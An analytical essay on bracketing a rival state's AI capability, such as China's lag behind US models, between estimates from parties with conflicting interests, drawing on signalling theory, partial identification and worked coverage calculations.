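# Bracketing a rival state's AI capability with estimates from parties whose interests conflict

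## What does it mean to bracket a rival's AI capability?

No outsider can fully measure a foreign country's AI programme, so anyone who needs to know how strong it is relies on published estimates. Most of those who publish them, whether governments, chip sellers or AI laboratories, gain if readers believe a high number or a low one. An analyst can deal with this by bracketing, which means treating the lowest and highest estimates as limits on the true value. The analyst hopes that parties with opposing interests have erred in opposite directions, so that the true value lies between their estimates.

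A disagreement from the spring of 2026 is typical of the material. On 24 April the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek (2026) claimed "performance rivaling the world's top closed-source models", and the leading closed models are American. A week later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a test centre inside the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI had run the model itself and put it about eight months behind the best American ones. At face value, one party claims roughly no gap and the other a gap of eight months. The two announcements do not establish any of three different conclusions a reader might draw: that the true gap is between zero and eight months, that it is around four months,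 or that "zero to eight" works like the margin of error on an opinion poll.

Even the range depends on which figure the analyst uses for DeepSeek's side. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that on reasoning tests the model trails the frontier (the most capable models released) by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI read the scores in that report as placing V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's figure could therefore be zero, two, three or six months, and all four come from what one company published about one model. The choice among them can move the middle of the range from four months to seven.

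### The terms, on an invented case

Suppose a country runs an AI programme, called the target programme, and outsiders want to know how many units of something, such as chips, it has. A party is anyone who publishes an estimate and gains or loses depending on what others believe. Party A reports 200 units and party B reports 800. The range is the interval from the lowest estimate to the highest, here 200 to 800, and it doesn't change if ten more parties publish figures between those two. The range describes only what people have published, and bracketing is the further step of using it as bounds on the true number.

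Each report can miss the truth for several reasons at once. Bias is a party's systematic error in one direction, and it need not be deliberate: an agency whose job is to look for threats may count doubtful cases as threats without anyone intending to mislead. Noise is error that differs from one estimate to the next and has no fixed direction, like a miscopied figure or an unlucky sample. Shared error is error common to several parties because they rely on the same source, method or assumption. In symbols, for party *i*,

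report*ᵢ* = truth + shared error + bias*ᵢ* + noise*ᵢ*

and the only term in that line which a reader can see is the first. The table gives three situations in which the same two reports appear.

| | True value | Shared error | A's bias | A's noise | A reports | B's bias | B's noise | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 500 | 0 | −280 | −20 | 200 | +310 | −10 | 800 |
| Case 2 | 230 | 0 | −20 | −10 | 200 | +500 | +70 | 800 |
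| Case 3 | 900 | −350 | −250 | −100 | 200 | +300 | −50 | 800 |

In case 1, the two parties bias their estimates by similar amounts in opposite directions. In case 2, party A is nearly honest and party B exaggerates wildly. In case 3, both parties work from the same list of factories, which omits a large plant. Party B inflates what it finds on the list, but its estimate is still below the true figure.

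Shared error is easy to overlook because repetition looks like confirmation. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, put the Chinese lag in 2026 at three to six months or, on broader estimates, closer to seven. It cited DeepSeek's own release for the first figure and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, for the second. An analyst who counted the article as a third estimate would add no information and would count any mistake in the two original estimates again.

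The last term is coverage, the probability that a range made in a given way contains the true value. If analysts made a hundred ranges by the same method from the same sort of parties, and seventy turned out to contain the true value, the method's coverage would be about 70 per cent. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a similar term in *2.37 coverage probability* as the probability that a specified interval contains the true value. The two terms differ mostly in emphasis. A laboratory can usually attach the probability to a particular interval, whereas with published estimates of a foreign programme, only the method of making ranges could have a track record.

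### Three readings of "between 200 and 800"

On the weakest reading, the range means only that the true value lies somewhere inside it. That is correct in cases 1 and 2 and wrong in case 3. The reader sees the same two numbers in every case, so distinguishing case 3 from the others requires further evidence, for instance that A errs downwards and B upwards, and that they did not both count from the same defective list.

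A stronger reading is that the truth lies near the middle, which holds only in case 1. The midpoint is a good estimate only if the two parties' total errors are opposite in direction and about equal in size, and there is no general reason for, say, a government and a chip company to exaggerate by the same amount. The midpoint is also open to manipulation. If party B had reported 1,400 instead of 800, the midpoint would have risen from 500 to 800 with no change in the target programme. The same exaggeration would make the weaker reading safer, because a wider range is more likely to contain the truth. The midpoint also depends on the scale. Halfway between 200 and 800 is 500 by addition but 400 by multiplication, since 400 is twice 200 and half of 800. For quantities that people compare in multiples, as they often do with computing power, the second midpoint is at least as natural.

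The third reading treats the range as a probability interval, such as a 95 per cent interval. This reading has the most precise meaning, but two published numbers come least close to supporting it. In its entry on the coverage interval, JCGM requires "a stated probability, based on the information available", so an interval without a probability does not qualify. JCGM also notes that the interval need not be centred on the measured value. Even a genuine probability interval would therefore not justify the second reading, and a 95 per cent interval would not quite justify the first, because it allows for a miss one time in twenty.

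CAISI's evaluation includes an actual confidence interval, which shows how one differs from a bracket. CAISI fitted a statistical model to many AI systems' answers to many test questions, and used it to estimate a capability score for V4 Pro with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 772 to 828. On that scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a given task, so 28 points either way change the odds by about a sixth. The 95 per cent is derived from the data and the model, and it applies to a score on the tests that CAISI chose. CAISI stated the lag only as "about 8 months", without an interval, and DeepSeek gave none for its claim to rival the best models, so putting the two claims side by side does not produce a confidence interval.

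If two parties are honest and unbiased, their errors are unrelated, and each is as likely to estimate too high as too low, the range between their estimates has a one-half chance of containing the truth. There are four equally likely outcomes: both low, both high, A low with B high, and A high with B low. The range contains the truth only in the last two. Biases in opposite directions raise that probability and shared error tends to lower it, but nobody can tell by how much from the figures 200 and 800 alone.

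Another kind of range looks similar but mainly records how much a capability gap has varied over time. Epoch AI found that the gap between Chinese and American models had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. That range would exist even if every measurement were exact, and it sets no limit on what the gap is today.

### What "capability" can mean

Two parties estimating a rival's AI capability often measure different things, unlike the parties discussed so far. When they do, there is no single true value for the range between their estimates to contain. "Capability" is used to mean at least six different quantities.

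| Quantity | The question it answers | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Measured model performance | How well does a given model do on a given set of tests? | Almost everything for open-weight models, a good deal for other released ones, nothing for models kept private |
| Lag | How long after a leading model's release did the rival release one of equal measured capability? | Release dates and scores, from which anyone can calculate it |
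| Chip output | How many AI chips does the programme's industry make in a year? | Indirect signs, such as factory equipment and the chips that reach buyers |
| Installed compute | How much processing power for training and running models does the programme have at work? | Some large data centres, but no full inventory |
| Training cost | What did it spend to produce a model? | Little beyond what the developer discloses |
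| Military use | What can its armed forces do with AI? | Very little in peacetime |

Performance and lag are the two measures people most often confuse. In April 2026, the month DeepSeek released V4, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. That figure and CAISI's eight months could both be right, because they measure different things. A score gap compares two models on the same day, while a lag is the time between one model reaching a score and another matching it. On a test where the best models are already near full marks, scores bunch together, and two or three points can represent many months of work. When the leader releases a much better model, the score gap widens immediately, but the lag grows only as time passes.

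The choice of test matters as much. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that figure in the autumn of 2026 from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Within a couple of months, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of about 28 per cent. The models and the index's method had also changed in the meantime, so 3 and 28 per cent are not the ends of a range for one quantity.

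Estimates of lag depend on which groups of models are compared and over what period. Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026, and Chinese models seven months behind American ones since 2023. Estimates also depend on whether they describe actual or hypothetical conditions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely in American footsteps. A reader who saw these figures in separate headlines might take them for rival estimates, but they answer different questions. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, similarly distinguish homegrown capability from capability derived from the United States, for example through smuggled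 chips or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The inputs to AI do not convert into lag at any fixed rate. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. An analyst who knew only the first figure would probably have guessed a much longer lag. Chip output also doesn't determine installed compute, because a country can import chips, smuggle them or rent time on machines abroad, and some of the chips it makes may be sitting in a warehouse. Two accurate counts of the same production can even differ by a factor of two if one counts chips and the other counts dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, because an AI chip may contain one die or several.

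Training cost is even harder to bracket, because the developer holds the accounts. 80,000 Hours recalls DeepSeek's claim to have trained the model that startled markets in January 2025 for just $6 million. Such a figure may cover only the final training run, or also the failed experiments, salaries and machines, so accurate figures can differ by a large multiple. Open weights do not help much, because anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 Pro and test what it does, but that does not settle which chips it was trained on. Chris McGuire, one of three contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, pointed out that DeepSeek named the chips behind its earlier V3 model but left them out of the V4 report, while American officials asserted that the company had used smuggled Nvidia chips.

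Of the quantities in the table, military use is the least closely tied to published scores. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence official it interviewed, thought a three-month gap between models could vanish if the other side put its models to use faster. In the Council's piece, Michael Horowitz similarly distinguishes building the best model from getting good-enough models into wide use. Even the best-observed quantities in the table are limited, because outsiders can calculate a lag only between the models they can see. In the same Cipher Brief article, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec noted that China operates models it has not released, so the actual gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

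These figures all come from the American and Chinese governments and their agencies; from companies that build models or sell the chips to run them; and from research institutes, think tanks, financial analysts and news outlets, which depend on readers, funders or clients. Some of these sources take their own measurements, and many pass on measurements made by others. All of them count as parties here, including those that sound independent.

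## Which way does each party's interest push its estimate?

Speakers' business interests explain some of the best-known statements about China's AI better than their nationality does. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds" behind the United States. He wants permission to sell chips in China. In January 2026 Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing that the gap might be widening. His laboratory competes in a country that is short of chips. An analyst who sorted parties by country to find opposite biases, assuming that Americans understate China's AI and the Chinese overstate it, would have expected the reverse of both remarks.

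### What the parties said and what they stood to gain

Huang made his remark on a podcast with two technology investors, and Tuquero (2026) presents it alongside those of other executives and officials in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, a fact-check for PolitiFact. Nvidia has a large stake in whether it can sell chips to China. Huang had complained on an earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He argues that a ban on sales pushes Chinese companies to build better chips of their own. The closer China already is, the less a ban seems to protect, so Nvidia gains if Washington believes that the gap between models is small.

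Nvidia's interest pushes estimates of Chinese models up, but it pushes estimates of current Chinese chips down because no seller wants customers to think a rival's product is as good. Huang said on CNBC in October 2025 that the United States was "way ahead on chips" while China was "right there on infrastructure and AI models", according to NDTV Profit's *US Not Far Ahead Of China In AI Race*. Nvidia's interest pushes estimates of future Chinese chips up, since its argument against chip restrictions depends on Washington worrying about Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. In December 2026 Huang told members of Congress that restrictions could give Huawei "a protected home market", as Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* reported.

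A single policy can benefit from either a small or a large estimate of the gap, depending on the argument its supporters need to make. In June 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that Chinese models were "three to six months behind" while arguing that overly strict export controls might backfire. On 13 January 2026 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, and on the same day President Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a tremendous amount". The small gap had been a reason to loosen the controls, and the large one could reassure anyone worried about the result of loosening them.

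The H200 decision also reversed the roles a reader might expect, because the officials who wanted to sell to China gave a higher estimate of its capability than a China hawk who opposed the sale. According to a Bloomberg report that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do it. He added that critical components of Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, and he called the existing controls "highly effective".

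Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wants tighter controls. In *2028* (2026), it says it thinks the United States might lock in a 12-to-24-month lead by closing the gaps in its controls. That figure is easy to misquote as the present lead, which Anthropic puts only at "at least several months", and it calls such estimates uncertain. It attributes China's closeness to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Three US agencies made the distillation charge in September 2026, and Beijing replied that many AI companies use the technique, as Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported. If Chinese models are close only because their makers evade the controls and copy American models, Anthropic can concede a gap of a few months and still maintain that controls work.

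Chinese statements are just as mixed. In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, told the *People's Daily* that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements. At the conference where Tang spoke, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. According to Anthropic, however, Chinese officials and state media call the export controls futile, which implies a stronger programme than Tang and Lin described.

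### Why a state would misstate its own strength

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in the context of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why two states fight when a negotiated split could leave both better off. In his example, the states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know about their own forces, but they don't because each can gain by misleading the other. A state may exaggerate its capability to deter challenges or win concessions, or conceal it if revealing it would leave the state vulnerable.

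A state can't convince a rival of its strength merely by announcing it. If the rival demanded less whenever it heard "we are strong", weak states would say so too, and the rival would learn nothing. Fearon's remedy is a signal that requires some sacrifice from the sender, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. A Chinese official's speech about AI requires almost none. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to test is more informative, but it limits exaggeration much more than concealment, since a laboratory may be keeping a better model to itself.

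Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains why a strong state might pretend to be weak. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to stop American forces from advancing through North Korea. A visible build-up might have deterred them, but China hid its army, giving up deterrence to gain surprise. In late November American commanders estimated that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops, when more than 300,000 had already crossed the border.

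Slantchev's model has two players. Player 1 is either strong or weak, and player 2 doesn't know which. Player 1 makes a demand, which player 2 can accept or reject. If she rejects it they fight, and she can first pay a cost *k* to arm. Arming lowers player 1's chance of winning by *s* if he is strong and by *w* if he is weak. Slantchev assumes that *k* lies between *w* and *s*, so that arming is worth the price only against a strong opponent. Player 2 then arms if she puts the probability that he is strong above

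(*k* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

To take invented numbers, suppose that arming lowers a strong opponent's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and a weak one's by 5, and that it costs 15 per cent of what is at stake. Arming is then worthwhile for player 2 only if she puts the chance that player 1 is strong above 10/25, or 40 per cent. If a strong player 1 keeps her belief below that threshold, she does not arm, and his chance of winning is 30 points higher than if she had. To do this, he must make the modest demand that a weak player would make. Slantchev shows that a strong player will sometimes accept this, so the lack of a costly signal does not prove that a player is weak.

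The model applies to AI if tightening export controls, which cost American companies sales, takes the place of arming. If Washington would tighten controls only against a strong Chinese programme, Beijing has a reason to make a strong programme look mediocre. But some Americans argue that controls are pointless against a rival that can make its own chips. If Beijing expected that argument to win, it would have a reason to advertise the programme's strength. Analysts therefore need a view of how a state's rival would react before they can use Fearon's theory or Slantchev's to predict whether the state would hide its strength or advertise it.

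Both theories are about crises, whereas the competition over AI has gone on for years in peacetime. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states in peacetime competition do sometimes gain by revealing secret capabilities, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. Their shorter essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), illustrates concealment with the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The Soviets could counter it by building quieter submarines, and did so once a spy ring told them about it. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it could intercept Soviet air-defence communications, to expose Soviet lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. The capability was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

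A state can also reveal what a capability does and hide how it works, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. DeepSeek did something similar, whatever its reasons, when it released V4 Pro without naming the chips used to train it. If the chips were smuggled, naming them would help American officials cut off the supply.

The table applies the three arguments to a state describing its own AI programme. The columns for investors and budget-makers extend the reasoning beyond relations between rival states.

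| | To a rival | To investors | To its own budget-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Stronger than it is, to deter or win concessions; weaker, if exposure would invite countermeasures | Stronger than it is, because investors pay for success | Weaker than it is, if a gap brings in money |
| Slantchev | Weaker than it is, if the rival would respond to strength by preparing | Modest claims in public, even at the price of some investment | The truth in private, weakness in public |
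| Green and Long | Openness about what others could copy and the rival would be slow to counter; silence about what is unique and easily countered | Results without methods | Details for a few cleared officials, assurances for the rest |

A government's interests conflict, because a rival can read anything it publishes for investors or budget-makers. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long, stresses that such displays reach domestic, allied and hostile audiences at once. He recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible with their missiles and antennae on deck, while the better American ships kept their missiles hidden in the hull. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state may also disclose a capability to provoke competitors into spending on defences against something they only partly understand.

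Secrecy also causes unintended errors. Green and Long describe American war games in which participants learn only that a secret capability exists and must trust that it will work. One war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". An official who has seen only part of a programme can give an honest estimate that is far too low.

### Threat inflation and claims that a policy works

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, usually to obtain money, powers or a change of policy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding comes close to accusing Anthropic of it in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Its May 2026 paper gives 2028. Ding thinks Anthropic always presents the window for action as about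 to close, and uses that urgency strategically. The changed date is weak evidence of this, since honest forecasters also revise their dates, and AI had advanced quickly in the meantime.

A party may also understate a rival's capability to make a policy look successful. An agency that administers export controls has reasons both to overstate and to understate it. The benefit of the controls is the difference between what China would have without them and what it has now, so the agency looks best when the first estimate is high and the second is low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly. The low figure suggested that the controls were working, and the warning supported keeping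 them and enforcing them harder.

The two claims are compatible, and both may have been true. But an analyst who labels the Commerce Department "biased upwards" or "biased downwards" will misjudge about half of its claims, because its incentives should push its estimates of China's present output too low and its forecasts of what China would do without controls too high. The department also contains the centre that put DeepSeek's model eight months behind and has the authority to license chip sales to China, which complicates its incentives further. By December 2025 the administration was defending a licence to sell, and its officials reportedly relied on an estimate that Huawei's output would reach "a few million" chips in 2026.

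Anthropic's argument has a similar structure, since the company calls the controls "incredibly successful" and also says that they have not gone far enough. On this argument, a large American lead shows that the controls are working and Washington should keep them, while a small lead shows that China is exploiting loopholes that Washington should close. Because either result supports having controls, the policy argument is hard to refute by measuring the lead, and Anthropic has less reason to distort the current figure than its critics might assume.

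### How to assign a direction to a party

A party's interest may push its estimate up for one quantity or occasion and down for another. Four questions help identify the direction, and the analyst should answer them as fully as possible before looking at the estimate.

1. What decision is at stake, and by what argument would the estimate affect it? "China is close" can support looser controls, because they have failed, or tighter ones, because the lead is in danger. The analyst needs the argument that this party actually makes.
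2. Who is the audience? Shareholders, legislators and foreign governments reward different answers.
3. What happens to the party if the claim turns out to be wrong? Testimony under oath and audited accounts carry penalties that a podcast doesn't. A vague claim carries almost none anywhere.
4. Does the statement run against the party's interest? People seldom volunteer something that damages them unless they believe it, so such a statement deserves more weight.

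The possible results are up, down and undetermined.

Analysts are most easily fooled on the last question, because a surprising statement can still serve the speaker's interest. Moolenaar's low estimate of Huawei is surprising from a China hawk, but it supported his case for keeping the controls. Ren's modesty looks more like a statement against interest, since Huawei sells chips, but Huawei also stood to gain if Washington worried about it less. His interview could even be used as evidence of boasting. Moolenaar's letter says that Huawei was quick to present its chip as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's, and cites a Reuters report whose headline has Ren saying that the US exaggerates Huawei's achievements. Each side could quote the part that supported its case, because Ren had said both that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind and that linking many of them together could make up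 for it.

Huang's "nanoseconds" is a fairly easy case. Washington was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell advanced chips in China, and Huang argued that bans strengthen Chinese rivals. His immediate audience was investors, but policymakers could hear him too. Nobody could ever show that "nanoseconds" was wrong, because nobody could take it as a measurement. The word also agreed with Nvidia's interest, which pushes estimates of Chinese models up, so it shouldn't set either end of any range.

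Huang's claims about smuggling show how a penalty for false statements can narrow a claim. In November 2025 he said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, a claim specific enough to be proved false. Senators read it back to him a year later while he was under oath, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. By then Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, claimed only that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

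Tang Jie's remark is harder to classify. It could affect customers' choice of model, Beijing's distribution of money and scarce chips, or American export controls. His audience was mostly Chinese researchers and executives, with reporters present, and his claim that the gap "may be widening" is too hedged for anyone to punish. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same week, and a warning that Chinese AI is falling behind doesn't help to sell shares. But a laboratory that wants more computing power gains if Beijing believes the gap is growing. These interests push his estimate in opposite directions and nothing public shows which is stronger, so an analyst can't confidently treat the remark as an admission against interest or correct it upwards as lobbying.

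### Can an analyst invent a motive for anything?

The main objection to this procedure is that analysts can easily find a motive once they know the statement. If Ren had claimed that Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's, analysts would have said he was trying to sell more chips. He actually said they lagged, and analysts can say he wanted to avoid tighter controls. An account of his motives that fits both statements equally well provides no evidence about either.

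The parties often attribute one another's positions to self-interest. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records Senator Elizabeth Warren's charge that Huang spent years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that American laboratories support chip controls because they want protection from competition. Anthropic takes Chinese executives' complaints about a chip shortage as confirmation that controls work, and says that officials who call the controls futile are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". The executives also have a reason to influence American policymakers, since they want chips, but Anthropic looks for a motive only where it disagrees with the speaker.

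A motive also doesn't make an estimate wrong. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put Chinese models six months behind, which is the upper end of Sacks's estimate of three to six months. Their interests were at least different, since Google competes with Chinese laboratories and Sacks was arguing for looser controls. They may have agreed because the figure was about right, or because both had read the same benchmarks.

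The analyst can best answer the objection by treating the assigned direction as a prediction that can fail. The analyst writes it down before seeing the estimate, applies the same questions to friendly and hostile parties, and accepts "undetermined" as a common result. The analyst then checks whether the party's estimate shifts as predicted when its interest changes but the target programme does not. Sacks offers a rough example. In June 2025, while arguing against strict controls, he stressed how close China was. In January 2026, a week after the H200 approval, he stressed that American models and chips were better. This is the expected shift, but the two remarks don't contradict each other, and anyone who selects them afterwards already knows that they fit the prediction.

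Nvidia could provide a cleaner test if it ever gave up the Chinese market for good, because its executives should then have less reason to stress how close Chinese models are. If they kept stressing it just as often, the case for an upward bias would be weaker, and analysts would have more reason to think the executives had believed it all along. Nvidia's interest has not clearly changed so far. In late 2026, during the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, the company said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, but Huang returned and went on arguing for sales there.

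## When does the range contain the true value, and when does it miss?

Once an analyst has a view of which way each party leans, the argument for bracketing is very short. Suppose party A's estimate is no higher than the true value and party B's is no lower. Then the true value lies between the two estimates, or exactly on one of them. In symbols, with *T* for the true value,

if A ≤ *T* and *T* ≤ B, then A ≤ *T* ≤ B.

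If A's estimate is too low and B's is too high, the true value must lie between them, so when a range misses it, at least one of those two premises was false. The parties don't have to be accurate, or even work independently. The hard part is knowing that both premises hold when nobody can observe the true value.

### Bounds from weak assumptions

Economists call a quantity bracketed in this way partially identified, which means that the data and the assumptions confine it to a set smaller than everything logically possible but larger than a single point (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). Manski suggests that the first well-known example came in 1934, when the economist Ragnar Frisch studied the slope of a line through points whose horizontal positions contained random error. Such error makes the ordinary fitted line too flat. Predicting the horizontal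 position from the vertical one instead makes the line too steep, so the true slope lies between the two estimates.

Manski also proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", by which an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. Assuming that A is too low and B is too high gives a range. Assuming also that they are wrong by the same amount reduces the range to its midpoint, which fewer people have reason to believe.

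Published estimates of a foreign AI programme don't fit this approach as neatly as Frisch's lines do. Manski starts from data, adds weak assumptions that people with different views can accept, and reports the resulting bound however wide it is. A chip company or a ministry usually starts from strong assumptions and reports one number. When two such numbers contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions, Manski calls them "dueling certitudes". They become a lower and an upper bound only if the analyst adds an assumption about the sign of each error, which needs evidence from outside the estimates. An analyst who decides that one party's estimate is too low because it is the lower of the two has assumed the conclusion, since one of any two different numbers must be lower.

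In some fields, researchers have evidence about whether a method's estimates are too high or too low. Economists often use one of two methods to estimate how much a job-training course raises earnings. Matching compares trainees with other people who had earned the same before the course. Difference-in-differences compares the change in trainees' earnings with the change in the earnings of people who didn't take the course. Park and Sasaki (2024), in *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences*, compared published estimates from both methods with the results of experiments that assigned places at random. Matching underestimated the effect, and difference-in-differences overestimated it.

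A plausible reason is that people who sign up for training usually earn less than others in normal times and have often just had an especially bad year. Their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway, and difference-in-differences counts that recovery as an effect of the course. Matching pairs a trainee with someone who had an equally bad year but may normally earn more, in which case that person's earnings recover further.

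The order of the matching and difference-in-differences estimates doesn't settle where the truth is. Park and Sasaki found that matching gave the lower estimate in all four data sets they examined, but their proof that the truth lies between the two also requires the assumption behind at least one method (matching, difference-in-differences or a hybrid of them) to be true. Economists could check their estimates against the experiments. Nobody can run an experiment that reveals how many chips a foreign programme has, so an analyst of AI has to argue from the parties' motives, or from how accurate similar parties' estimates were in earlier cases where the truth came out.

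Bias must also be large enough to outweigh noise, because a party that leans low on average will sometimes publish a figure that is too high. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, faced this problem when they estimated how firearm homicides in Missouri changed after the state repealed its law requiring a permit to buy a handgun. They compared the change in Missouri with the change in two control groups, one whose homicide rate had been lower than Missouri's and one whose rate had been higher. A recession might raise homicides more where they were already common. The comparison with the low-homicide group would then overstate the effect of the repeal, and the comparison with the high-homicide group would understate it. If the recession worked the other way, the errors would swap signs and the truth would still lie between them.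 Hasegawa and colleagues therefore needed to know only that the biases were opposite, not which comparison was too high.

Hasegawa and colleagues' two comparisons bracketed the effect between 0.9 and 1.3 extra homicides per 100,000 people. But the mathematical guarantee applies to the values the comparisons would give on average, so they allowed for noise at both ends, which widened the range to 0.6–1.7. They could calculate that margin from their data. Parties that estimate foreign AI programmes seldom publish a margin, and an analyst who uses two of their estimates as bounds without adding one is in effect assuming that the noise is negligible.

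### How often two estimates contain the truth

Two estimates miss the truth in exactly two ways: both are above it, or both are below it. So

coverage = 1 − P(both above) − P(both below)

If the parties' errors are unrelated, each of those probabilities is a product of two simpler ones. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that A's estimate is too low and 80 per cent sure that B's is too high. The chance that both are above the truth is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance that both are below it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Coverage is therefore 68 per cent, so the range misses about one time in three even though the analyst is fairly sure of each judgement.

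To calculate these chances from the biases, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the noise. This example uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s* for each party, so about two-thirds of the noise falls within *s* of zero and about 95 per cent within 2*s*. If A's bias is −*s*, A's estimate is above the truth only when its noise is more than +*s*, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. If B's bias is +*s*, B's estimate is above the truth 84.1 per cent of the time. The chance that both are above is 0.159 × 0.841, or 13.3 per cent, and by symmetry the chance that both are below is the same. Coverage is therefore the remaining 73 per cent. The table gives coverage and the average width of the range for other biases.

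| A's bias | B's bias | A above truth | B above truth | Both above | Both below | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.1*s* |
| −*s* | +*s* | 15.9% | 84.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 73% | 2.1*s* |
| −2*s* | +2*s* | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 96% | 4.0*s* |
| +*s* | +*s* | 84.1% | 84.1% | 70.8% | 2.5% | 27% | 1.1*s* |
| 0 | +2*s* | 50% | 97.7% | 48.9% | 1.1% | 50% | 2.1*s* |

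If two parties both lean high by *s*, their range contains the true value much less often than the range from two unbiased parties. An analyst who misjudges the direction of one party's bias may think the range has a 73 per cent chance of containing the true value when the chance is 27 per cent.

In the last row, one party is honest and the other exaggerates strongly, yet coverage is no better than for two honest parties. The exaggerator's estimate is almost always above the true value, but the honest party's is below it only half the time, however much the other exaggerates. When the parties lean in opposite directions, coverage can't exceed the chance that the less biased one errs in the direction it leans. If A leans low by half of *s* and B leans high by 3*s*, coverage is 69 per cent, and further exaggeration by B would add almost nothing. Pairing a careful test laboratory with a boastful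 company is therefore a poor way to get bounds, although the laboratory's figure may be an excellent estimate by itself.

These percentages are averages over all the ranges such parties would produce, and narrow ranges contain the true value less often than wide ones. When two unbiased parties publish figures half a standard deviation apart, the range between them contains the true value only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the figures are three standard deviations apart. If two parties nearly agree, the true value may well be near both figures, but it probably isn't between them.

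Adding parties makes the range more likely to contain the true value if their errors are unrelated. Three unbiased estimates with unrelated errors all fall on the same side of the truth a quarter of the time, so their range contains it 75 per cent of the time. With five such estimates, this rises to 94 per cent. In practice, though, many parties depend on the same few sources.

### When both parties start from the same number

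Suppose A and B both rely on one source, whose error is normally distributed with standard deviation 2*b*. A wants a low number and subtracts *b* from the source's figure, while B wants a high one and adds *b*. Neither makes any other error. The range between their estimates contains the true value only if the source is wrong by no more than *b*, or half a standard deviation, which happens 38 per cent of the time.

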